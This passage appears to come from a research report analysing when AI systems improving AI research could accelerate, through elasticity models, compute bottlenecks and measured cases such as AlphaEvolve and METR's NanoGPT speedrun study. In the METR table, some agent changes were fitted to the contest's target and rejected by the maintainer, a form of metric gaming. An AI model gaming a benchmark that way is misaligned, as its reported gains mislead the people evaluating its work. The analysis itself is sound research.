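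The 4-bit experiments support Josephson on this point. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their recipes didn't settle until well after 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better before that. Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 150 billion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. But the final difference between the best recipe and NVIDIA's earlier one was only 0.36 percentage points of loss, and a large advantage should show up much sooner.

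### Real divisions or one scale

There is a good case for treating the three kinds as regions of a single scale. A developer with a fixed budget cares about performance per dollar, and doubling the speed raises effective compute as much as halving the FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues describe the difference between low and high compute as more of a continuum than a sharp line. A ceiling gain could then be the far end of the scale, where the compute-equivalent gain becomes infinite, and no finite experiment can distinguish an infinite gain from a millionfold one.

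The hard cases show that the three kinds describe comparisons between two methods, rather than single methods. Each comparison needs a stated unit of resource use and a stated list of fixed inputs. The 4-bit recipe's gains of 0.74 in FLOP and 2.0 in chip-hours are both correct because they use different units.

The distinction between throughput and compute efficiency therefore matters little to someone who pays by the chip-hour, though it still matters to a regulator who counts FLOP.

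The distinction between efficiency and ceiling gains is firmer, because changing the unit from FLOP to chip-hours or dollars never makes an infinite gain finite. Only allowing a fixed input, such as memory or text, to increase can do that.

A developer may still be unable to tell whether a method has a true ceiling or just needs more compute than the developer has. In the example above, the standard method has no ceiling that stops it from matching the new method's result at 10²⁶ FLOP, but the new method's gain there is 100, so the standard method would need 10²⁸ FLOP.

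## Which kind of improvement each recursive loop needs

A developer can benefit from a single gain of any kind, but a recursive loop needs each gain to help produce the next. The important quantity is therefore how much a small improvement in today's systems adds to the rate of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition under which such a loop accelerates without extra people or chips.

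### The condition for acceleration

Economists measure such responses with elasticities. The elasticity of Y with respect to X is the percentage by which Y changes when X rises by 1 per cent and everything else stays the same. If Y = X^a, the elasticity equals a at every value of X. For most other functions, the elasticity varies with X, and a loop can stall when it falls.

Cunningham and colleagues write A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. In their notation C is capability, not compute, and T is training compute. Let V be the amount by which A increases per year, so that V/A is its growth rate. Three elasticities matter in the basic model:

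- x is the elasticity of V with respect to A when capability stays the same. It is low if past discoveries have used up the easy ideas.
- y is the elasticity of capability with respect to A.
- z is the elasticity of V with respect to capability, which measures how much better AI systems speed up research.

When A rises by 1 per cent, V rises by x per cent directly. Capability also rises by y per cent, which raises V by another yz per cent. Elasticities therefore multiply along a path and add across paths. In total V rises by x + yz per cent, so the growth rate V/A changes by x + yz − 1 per cent. It rises only if

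x + yz > 1

Suppose that x = 0.4, y = 0.5 and z = 1, so the sum x + yz is 0.9. By the time A has grown tenfold, its growth rate has fallen by 21 per cent. If AI systems contributed nothing to research, the sum would be 0.4 and the growth rate would have fallen by 75 per cent. So a loop can help a great deal without producing any acceleration. If z were 1.4, the sum would be 1.1 and the growth rate would be 26 per cent higher after the same tenfold increase.

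Automating all of AI research doesn't guarantee an acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. This is a reason to doubt the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion.

The sum of the elasticities can't stay above 1 forever. If it stayed at 1.1 and A initially tripled each year, A would become infinite after about nine years. At least one elasticity has to fall before then, and the kind of improvement largely determines which one falls and when.

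### How a low limit breaks a loop

Suppose that training consists of two processes and AI systems can improve only the second. If the compute costs of the two add up, overall efficiency follows

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. With A₁ = A₂ = 2, A is 1. If AI systems make the second process ten times as efficient, A₂ is 20 but A rises only to 1.82. It can never exceed 2. The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ is A/A₂, which falls from 0.5 to 0.09. This is Amdahl's law applied to research.

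The loop now runs from A₂ to A to capability and back to A₂, so this shrinking elasticity multiplies the combined elasticity of the rest of the path. Suppose x = 0.4 and the rest of the path has a combined elasticity of 2.4. At the start, the sum for A₂ is 0.4 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 1.6, and A₂ accelerates. When A₂ reaches 6, the sum has fallen to 1 and A₂ stops accelerating. Overall efficiency stops accelerating much earlier, when A₂ is 2.25 and A has risen by 6 per cent, because each improvement in A₂ adds less to A than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt.

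A limit on A₂ itself has the same effect, for example when a kernel can be made at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to contribute most where checking a result takes little compute, as in speeding up inference, and less to network design, where testing a design requires training a model. Some of the work that is easiest to automate therefore also has the least room for improvement.

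### The calibration

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiments and AI labour into one quantity, research effort. The condition becomes

return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises after a permanent 1 per cent increase in effort. During steady growth, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. On the assumption that both triple each year, the return is 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of e, or 2.72. The condition therefore holds if each index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

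A year's tripling of efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. Companies also triple their research effort each year by hiring people and buying chips. If they stopped adding people and chips, each of those 7 points would have to raise research effort by roughly 15 per cent to keep it tripling every year.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a factor of four is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

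The 9 per cent average is probably too high. It relies on people's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think overstate the gain, and faster engineers don't speed up research proportionally if experiments take just as long. But an average also hides any recent increase. If the first eight points together raised productivity by only 20 per cent and the last eight account for the rest, each of the last eight raised it by about 15 per cent, which is the threshold.

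The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimates, and effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The same 9 per cent would then be enough for acceleration. But effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

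Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the response of effort to capability. Older data suggest that one index point has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the effect on total effort. Even using the 30 per cent figure, that share, which no company publishes, would have to exceed one half to reach the threshold.

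In a note for METR, a research organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the calibration is more useful for identifying what companies should measure than for deciding whether the condition holds.

### Five loops

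The condition treats capability as one number and efficiency as another. Actual loops feed back different things, and what a loop feeds back determines which kind of improvement can sustain it.

| Loop | What it feeds back | Least gain that keeps it going | Where it stops | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model speeds up its own training and serving code | Chip time | Throughput gain | The chip's peak rate and the function's complexity | Published models |
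| Cheaper models supply more AI researchers | Research labour | Compute-efficiency gain in running models | Too few experiments, or work that cannot proceed in parallel | Published models |
| AI systems improve training methods on fixed hardware | Capability per FLOP | Compute-efficiency gain at the available scale | The method's ceiling, or the end of gains that work at that scale | Published models |
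| A model trains on problems it generates | Training data | Ceiling gain, in the practical sense of solving new problems in a realistic number of attempts | Problems it never solves, or answers it cannot check | Inference |
| An agent rewrites its scaffold | Tools, memory and instructions | Ceiling gain at the same compute per task | The best scaffold for that model | Inference |

Economists have modelled the feedback and its limits for the first three loops, and this report infers only which kind of improvement each one needs. For the last two, it infers the whole assignment from experiments on reinforcement learning and scaffolds, not from results of running either loop to its end.

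### A model that speeds up its own code

Faster code gives a developer more computation from the same chips. The model can use some of the saved time to look for further speed-ups, so throughput gains are enough to continue the loop. However, the loop is close to its limit. Suppose a run has 21 per cent utilisation, like Beam's, and each round of optimisation halves the remaining idle time. The first round speeds up the program by a factor of 1.65, the second by a further 1.48, the third by 1.32 and the fifth by 1.11. The total speed-up can never exceed a factor of 4.8, because at that point no idle time is left.

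Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes an explosion in speed from one in intelligence and notes that either could happen without the other. The argument for a speed explosion assumes that AI systems design computers and that speed doubles with every two years of their work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the designers now work twice as fast, and the one after takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But this requires that speed can keep doubling without limit. A program at 21 per cent utilisation can double in speed only 2.3 more times unless someone finds a way to compute the function with fewer operations.

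Faster code leaves the current model's abilities unchanged, but it can help the developer make a more capable successor because the same chip-hours now allow a larger training run. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 6.5 index points per factor of e, using all of that 4.8-fold speed-up for training would add about 10 points, a substantial gain that the developer can get only once.

### Cheaper models as extra researchers

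Suppose an AI system can do a researcher's job. If one copy takes c units of compute to run, a company with K units can run K/c copies, and halving c doubles that number. In a simulation of this loop by the research group Forethought, AI labour grows in proportion to the quality of the software while compute for experiments stays constant. Compute-efficiency gains are enough for this loop because the copies don't have to become more intelligent. Throughput gains also work until they run out.

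Cheaper inference can also combine with better training methods. Cunningham and colleagues show that its contribution adds to that of rising capability, so the two together can exceed the threshold even if neither does alone.

Running more copies of a model helps only if each copy has some chance of making progress. If one copy finds a particular improvement in one of every thousand attempts, a thousand copies will find it quickly. If the improvement requires an idea the model would almost never produce, doubling the number of copies makes no practical difference.

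Most models of automated research assume that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible for two main reasons. Some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, so a chain of ten three-day experiments takes thirty days however many researchers there are. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and combine what they find. Copies of one model may be easier to coordinate than people, but they share biases and tend to have similar ideas.

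Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the tools for dividing up research improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, they don't slow the loop. If they improve more slowly than the supply grows but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Hardly anyone has measured which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and observing when extra agents stop helping.

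A throughput gain can shorten a chain of experiments that must run one after another, which more copies cannot do. If faster code cuts each experiment from three days to one, a chain of ten takes ten days instead of thirty.

### Whether labour can replace compute

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Economists often describe production from two inputs with the formula

speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

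Here K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, both equal to 1 today, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K is fixed, progress has a maximum speed, even with unlimited labour.

| Research labour | Speed if ρ = −0.4 | Speed if ρ = −0.2 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
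| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

Researchers at Epoch AI cite an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to ρ = −0.4. If AI research were similar, adding AI researchers could never make it six times as fast, and progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

Tom Davidson rejects the comparison in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher were as good as their company's best instead of its median. He finds a maximum speed-up below tenfold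 implausible, given how much researchers could save by stopping bad experiments early, improving every part of the software and testing on smaller models. He also argues that progress needs only one route to remain open, so if large experiments become the constraint, AI researchers can turn to scaffolds or better training data.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so compute limits would matter mainly in the late stages of an explosion. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. In the table, however, progress with a thousand times today's labour is already only a third as fast at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0, which suggests that the constraint would appear earlier than he concludes.

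Davidson's most important reply is that the real input is experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Forethought had argued similarly in an earlier report that algorithmic improvements have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. A twofold efficiency gain doubles the number of experiments a company can run at a given level of capability, but it also doubles the effective compute of the company's largest training run. An experiment that uses 1 per cent as much compute as that run still needs the same amount of compute as before.

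In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate how readily labour can replace compute in AI research, and their result depends on how compute is measured. They used data from four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly the ratio of research compute to staff responded as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Labour can readily replace compute if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute and −0.10 when they counted experiments near the size of the company's largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

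The two results come from the same spending decisions. Compute became cheaper and companies spent a larger share of their budgets on it, as one would expect if compute can replace labour. But frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Spending a larger share on something that is getting more expensive suggests that nothing else can replace it.

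Whether the loop leads to explosive growth depends on how well labour can replace compute. Suppose that x is 0.4, that doubling all research inputs raises output by a factor of 2^0.8, and that compute and labour count equally. If labour can replace compute, the sum is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is above 1, so growth explodes. In the borderline case, where the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, only labour's half counts, and the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, which is too low for an explosion. If labour can't replace compute, the sum eventually falls to x, so an explosion would require x to exceed 1. But if x exceeded 1, a constant number of human researchers would already have been enough to cause an explosion.

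The data can't settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the results, but a ratio that changed over the decade could, especially for near-frontier experiments.

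Davidson's reply works for gains that small experiments can reveal, but not for gains that appear only near the frontier, where efficiency gains don't reduce the compute that tests need. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 per cent of past algorithmic gains to methods that need large amounts of compute, and therefore expects the pace of self-improvement to depend on how easily AI systems can find such methods.

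### Efficiency research on fixed hardware

The third loop feeds efficiency directly into capability. With training compute T fixed, a better method raises effective compute, A × T, and the more capable model finds still better methods. Compute-efficiency gains can sustain this, but only if they work at the scale of the available hardware. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what happens otherwise:

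C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100. When A rises from 10 to 100, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000. When A rises from 100 to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the hardware is too small for the better methods. The elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, y, drops from 1 to 0, so the loop adds nothing further to research. If the developer then doubles T to 200, capability quadruples to 40,000, because the developer already has methods that can use the larger hardware.

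The real relationship is surely less abrupt, but past efficiency gains have also depended on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If the same research effort produced both rates, the return to research was less than half as large at small scale as at the frontier. If fixed hardware reduced the return in the same proportion, the threshold in the calibration would rise from 15 to about 35 per cent per index point.

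Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected compute to grow. Researchers therefore had little reason to look for methods that help only when hardware is fixed. AI systems with a fixed supply of chips would look for those methods, as academic groups already do to some extent. This reply is plausible, but nobody has yet measured the gains it predicts, so it weakens the historical evidence without providing new evidence.

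A fixed supply of hardware can also be large. DeepSeek, a Chinese company with limited access to advanced chips, trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to methods that work best at large scale, such as mixtures of experts. A company whose supply of chips stopped growing today could probably keep adopting such methods for some time before reaching the flat part of the formula.

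The supply of hardware can also grow, because better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this economic loop in a simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In the simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. This loop could escape the limit in C = min(A, T) × T, but only as fast as factories can produce chips.

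### Training on self-made problems

A model can write its own problems, attempt them and learn from the attempts that succeed. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help design the environments for this practice, which would ease a shortage of training data. The loop feeds back data and needs a continual supply of problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

Each round of the loop has to bring new problems within the model's reach. If the model only becomes more reliable on problems it already solves sometimes, the practice material runs out. Bringing new problems within reach may be only an efficiency gain by the strict definition, since a language model gives every answer some probability, but in practice it amounts to a ceiling gain.

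A simple example shows how the loop can continue or fade. Suppose problems are sorted into levels, and the model at first solves 10 per cent of level 1, 1 per cent of level 2, 0.1 per cent of level 3, and so on. Suppose also that mastering a level multiplies the success rate on all harder levels by m. If m is 10, the model solves 10 per cent of each new level when it gets there, and the loop continues indefinitely. If m is 5, it solves 5 per cent of level 2 when it gets there, 2.5 per cent of level 3 and only 0.02 per cent of level 10. With 16 attempts per problem, the chance of at least one success falls from 56 per cent at level 2 to 0.3 per cent at level 10, where the model has almost nothing to learn from. The numbers are invented, but the loop in this example has a threshold much like the one for acceleration.

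The reinforcement-learning experiments described earlier gave mixed results, so they don't establish which side of the threshold current models are on. Most also used problems written by people, with answers that a program could check. A model that sets its own problems also needs a way to check its answers, which a proof checker can provide in mathematics and program tests can provide in coding. If the model judges its own answers in areas where it makes systematic mistakes, practice will reinforce those mistakes.

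### Rewriting the scaffold

An agent can also improve its scaffold, the program around the model, by adding tools, reorganising its memory or changing its instructions, while the model's weights stay the same. If the new scaffold makes the agent better at programming, it can write a better scaffold next time.

A scaffold that does the same work with fewer tokens is an efficiency gain. It lets the agent try more ideas for the same money, but it doesn't by itself let the agent write a scaffold it couldn't write before. That takes a ceiling gain, where the new scaffold gets results the old one could not reach with the same compute per task. Giving a model a calculator or a searchable memory can do this, so the first few rounds of scaffold improvement may bring large ceiling gains.

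Only finitely many scaffolds exist up to a given length, so one of them is the best for a fixed model and a fixed amount of compute per task. The loop cannot improve on that scaffold, and it may stop earlier, at one that the agent can't improve although a better one exists. Nobody knows how far current scaffolds are from either point.

This limit depends on what counts as a scaffold. An agent could write a program that trains a new model and then uses that model to do the work. The old model's limits would not apply to the new one, but the agent would need training compute and data, so the limits of the third and fourth loops would apply.

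### Efficiency gains and the method's ceiling

The argument that efficiency gains alone can't carry a loop past its method's ceiling has six steps:

1. With the other stated inputs fixed, a method's performance stays below some limit at every finite amount of compute.
2. Throughput gains and compute-efficiency gains have the same effect on the method's performance as extra compute.
3. Any finite series of such gains is equivalent to a finite amount of extra compute.
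4. So performance stays below the limit after all of them.
5. At some point, the next improvement requires a system that performs at or above the limit.
6. So a loop that produces only these two kinds of gain eventually stops.

Step 3 is arithmetic, and step 4 follows from the first three. Step 2 is true by definition, but most real gains are less pure than the ones it describes. Cheaper computation can also change an input that the argument holds fixed. If a model costs half as much to run, a developer can let it think for twice as long about each question, which may raise the limit.

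Steps 1 and 5 are claims about the world. Step 1 can be proved for a few simple tasks, but it's a conjecture for research ability as a whole, where estimates of the limit depend heavily on which formula is fitted. Step 5 is more doubtful, because a system may find a method that performs better than the system itself does.

One reply to the argument is that the ceiling may be too far above present ability to matter for a long time. Two points support this reply, but neither is strong evidence about a ceiling. Forethought estimates that software improvements could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. That is a rough estimate of how efficient software could become, not of what today's methods can achieve with that efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues note that the capabilities index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of compute over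 many orders of magnitude, but a curve with a ceiling can be almost indistinguishable from a straight line until late in the curve.

A ceiling can also end acceleration well before performance approaches it. The method from the start of this report scores 0.50 / (1 + 1000/H) after H chip-hours. The elasticity of its score with respect to effective compute, y, is 1000/(1000 + H), which falls from 0.91 at 100 chip-hours to 0.5 at 1,000. If x = 0.4 and z = 1.5, the sum x + yz falls to 1 at 1,500 effective chip-hours, so acceleration ends at a score of 0.30, although the ceiling is 0.50. This assumes that research speeds up in proportion to a fixed power of the score. If the last few points of the score matter more for research than the first few, acceleration would last longer.

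The more serious reply is that making research cheaper can lead to ceiling gains. Suppose that one attempt in 100,000 leads to a method with a higher ceiling. A company that can afford 1,000 attempts a year would expect to wait about a century for one. If ten successive efficiency gains each halve the cost of an attempt, without raising the ceiling themselves, the company can afford 1,024,000 attempts a year and would expect to find about ten such methods a year.

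Chalmers makes a similar point about artificial intelligence in general. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain in software is not obviously extendible, since a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. But fast copies of human researchers could look for an extendible method, so a ceiling on one method does not limit a loop that can switch to another.

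This reply holds only if each attempt has more than a negligible chance of finding a better method and someone recognises that method when it appears. If the method's advantage only shows near the frontier, each test needs a lot of compute, which brings back the bottleneck. The six steps therefore show that efficiency gains cannot raise a ceiling themselves, but not that a loop producing them will stall.

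Chalmers also describes how a loop without a fixed method could still have a limit. If a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, even infinitely many generations would raise intelligence by only 21 per cent in total. This is ruled out by what he calls the proportionality thesis, the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

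### Narrow and broad capabilities

Only the abilities that help with AI research count toward the condition for acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that matter for the rest of the economy. AI systems could keep getting better at speeding up training and scoring well on research benchmarks while improving slowly at work whose results are hard to check.

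For broad capabilities to accelerate too, x + yz must exceed 1 by enough to offset any fall in how strongly those capabilities respond to better algorithms. Suppose the sum is 1.3, but each 1 per cent rise in efficiency lowers that response by 0.5 per cent. Algorithms accelerate, but the figure for broad capabilities is 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so their growth slows. This could happen if ordinary scaling is enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, while other skills need data that no one has collected. The same method would then still be improving steadily at optimising algorithms but be close to its ceiling on those other skills.

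Chalmers drew a similar distinction in 2010, between an ability that amplifies itself and the abilities people care about. Programming skill might amplify itself, because better programs can write better programs. Scientific skill or wisdom might not rise with it, and he warned that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still spread, since a system that optimises only for research benchmarks might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help where data is scarce. Chalmers says a system that is good at designing AI doesn't need the other abilities itself, as long as it can design systems that have them.

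## What AI systems have improved so far

The best-documented improvements that AI systems have made to AI are throughput gains. AI agents have also found compute-efficiency gains, mostly on models small enough to train in minutes. None of the cases below establishes a ceiling gain, and most of the tests could not have detected one.

### Faster execution

In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models. The models write variants of a program, an automatic test scores each variant, and the system picks promising ones for the models to change further. AlphaEvolve therefore works only on problems where a program can score the result.

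AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster by changing how the kernel divides a large matrix multiplication into smaller ones. This shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of the training time, so even an instantaneous version would have saved only that much. If training efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, it rises by 1 per cent in a little over three days.

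AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. According to Google Cloud, the rule recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google adopted a circuit design by AlphaEvolve for an upcoming AI chip, but this is a hardware improvement and so falls outside the three kinds.

Outside Google, the gains can be much larger. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. The difference between 1 per cent and 100 per cent probably comes from the starting code, since few companies tune their training programs as thoroughly as Google does.

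The same caution applies to a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3× in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. The models' skill has improved greatly, but if all of the 52× came from cutting the time the chip spends waiting, the original code was using under 2 per cent of the chip's peak rate. A run that already uses 21 per cent, like Beam's, could speed up by at most about 4.8× in this way.

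AI-written kernels can also beat carefully optimised code. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes TTT-Discover, a method that continues to train a model while it works on a problem. In January 2026, TTT-Discover produced a kernel for the protein-structure program AlphaFold that was over 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The kernel engineers who had set the task found that the AI-written kernel used a similar strategy to the best human entries but executed it better.

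In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, improved the code that serves it to users by rewriting kernels used in production, according to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026). Together with the model's wider work on kernels, this cut serving costs by 20 per cent, so the same money pays for 1.25 times as many answers. OpenAI had trained the model to write kernels in two programming languages and had invested in tools that check the results.

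GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on its own draft model, the small model that proposes tokens in speculative decoding. It ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size and structure, started the training, and stepped in when hardware failed or training became unstable. Token generation became over 15 per cent more efficient. Although the AI system redesigned a neural network, the main model only gained throughput, because speculative decoding leaves the distribution of its answers unchanged. These figures come from OpenAI, which sells the model and doesn't estimate what its engineers would have achieved in the same time without it.

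### Less compute on small models

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment called autoresearch, in which an agent edited the code that trains a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, aiming to lower the model's loss. Each trial lasted about five minutes on one H100 chip. Over about two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent, as Cunningham and Shetty report, or roughly half a per cent per successful change.

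The useful changes included new constants for the AdamW optimiser and an extra scaling factor in attention. Some changes only altered the random seed, so any gain came from luck rather than a better method. Karpathy said the adjustments were real and that he had missed them when tuning by hand, but that they were not yet groundbreaking research.

The NanoGPT speedrun allows a closer comparison with people. In this public contest, entrants train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on eight H100 chips as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The optimiser Muon began as an entry and cut the time by 21 per cent. By April 2026, four records were credited to AI agents, according to METR (2026). Two of these were throughput gains. One replaced slow loops with library calls, for a gain of about 1.2 per cent, and the other merged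 two chip operations, for about 0.9 per cent.

In July 2026, METR (2026) used the contest to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the person on a smaller budget, but less on a larger one.

METR first estimated what it costs people to speed up training. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six entries that together produced a 9.8 per cent speed-up, or 14 hours per percentage point. METR used a figure of 16 hours per point, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, and started them from the March 2026 record, a training time of 85.56 seconds.

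GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5 per cent faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have made it about 4 per cent faster.

METR also asked the contest's maintainer which changes were worth adopting. The table groups the main changes by kind. The gains are estimates from the agents' own runs, so they add up to more than the validated totals.

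| Change | Model | Gain | Kind | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter training schedule, with a larger share for long texts | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Compute efficiency | Good |
| Attention to fewer earlier tokens in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Compute efficiency | Acceptable, less general |
| Training past the schedule's end until the loss hits the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Fitted to the contest's target | Rejected |
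| Averaged weights in the output layer for the final test | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Compute efficiency | Good |
| Faster loading of training text | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Throughput | Good |
| Freezing part of the network just before the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Fitted to the contest's target | Rejected |

The maintainer would accept about 70 per cent of the ideas but described most of the work as fiddling with settings. GPT-5.5 alone produced around 650 variants, mostly different combinations of the same few settings.

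The horizons depend heavily on how much human labour a 1 per cent gain is assumed to cost. If it costs $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls from $3,300 to $120. If it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's set-up also made the agents look expensive, because they had 32 chips constantly available and experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of most budgets. Judging by METR's curves, though, cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the maximum speed-up much. The validated gains of 1 to 1.5 per cent are therefore more informative than the dollar figures.

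METR's results may already be out of date. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports scores of 2.65 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 9.69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal NanoGPT test. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5 per cent, so the test doesn't rank models by general ability. The scores aren't comparable with METR's results unless both tests started from the same record. METR found that agents starting from an older record had already seen later solutions in their training data, so they can appear to discover solutions they are recalling.

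### Where the gains went

These are the main cases, with the place where each gain took effect.

| AI system | What it could change | Gain | Where it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Division of matrix products in a kernel | 1% less training time | Training of Gemini |
| AlphaEvolve | Job scheduling | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Google's data centres |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Production kernels | 20% lower serving costs | Serving of OpenAI's models |
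| GPT-5.6 Sol | Its own draft model | Over 15% more efficient token generation | Serving of GPT-5.6 |
| TTT-Discover | One AlphaFold kernel | Over 15% faster | A kernel-writing task |
| Autoresearch agent | Training code for a small model | About 11% less time to match GPT-2 | Karpathy's nanochat project |
| Opus 4.8 | Speedrun code | About 1.5% less time | METR's experiment |

AlphaEvolve's kernel is the clearest example of a closed loop, because Gemini models helped speed up the training of Gemini models, but the speedup was worth about three days of ordinary progress. GPT-5.6's savings feed back through cheaper inference. If OpenAI applied the full 20 per cent saving to running its own research agents, it could run a quarter more of them on the same budget. The compute-efficiency gains in the table were measured on models far smaller than any frontier model. Muon, a human-invented method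 from the speedrun, has spread to very large models, but tuned constants are less likely to carry over.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty offer an explanation for why agents make quick gains and then slow down. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can eventually reach every apple, while a robot works faster but only reaches the lower branches. If people and robots have spent x_H and x_A, the share of apples left is

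λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

where λ is the share within the robot's reach, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and robots find apples per unit of spending. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick, and the second is the high ones.

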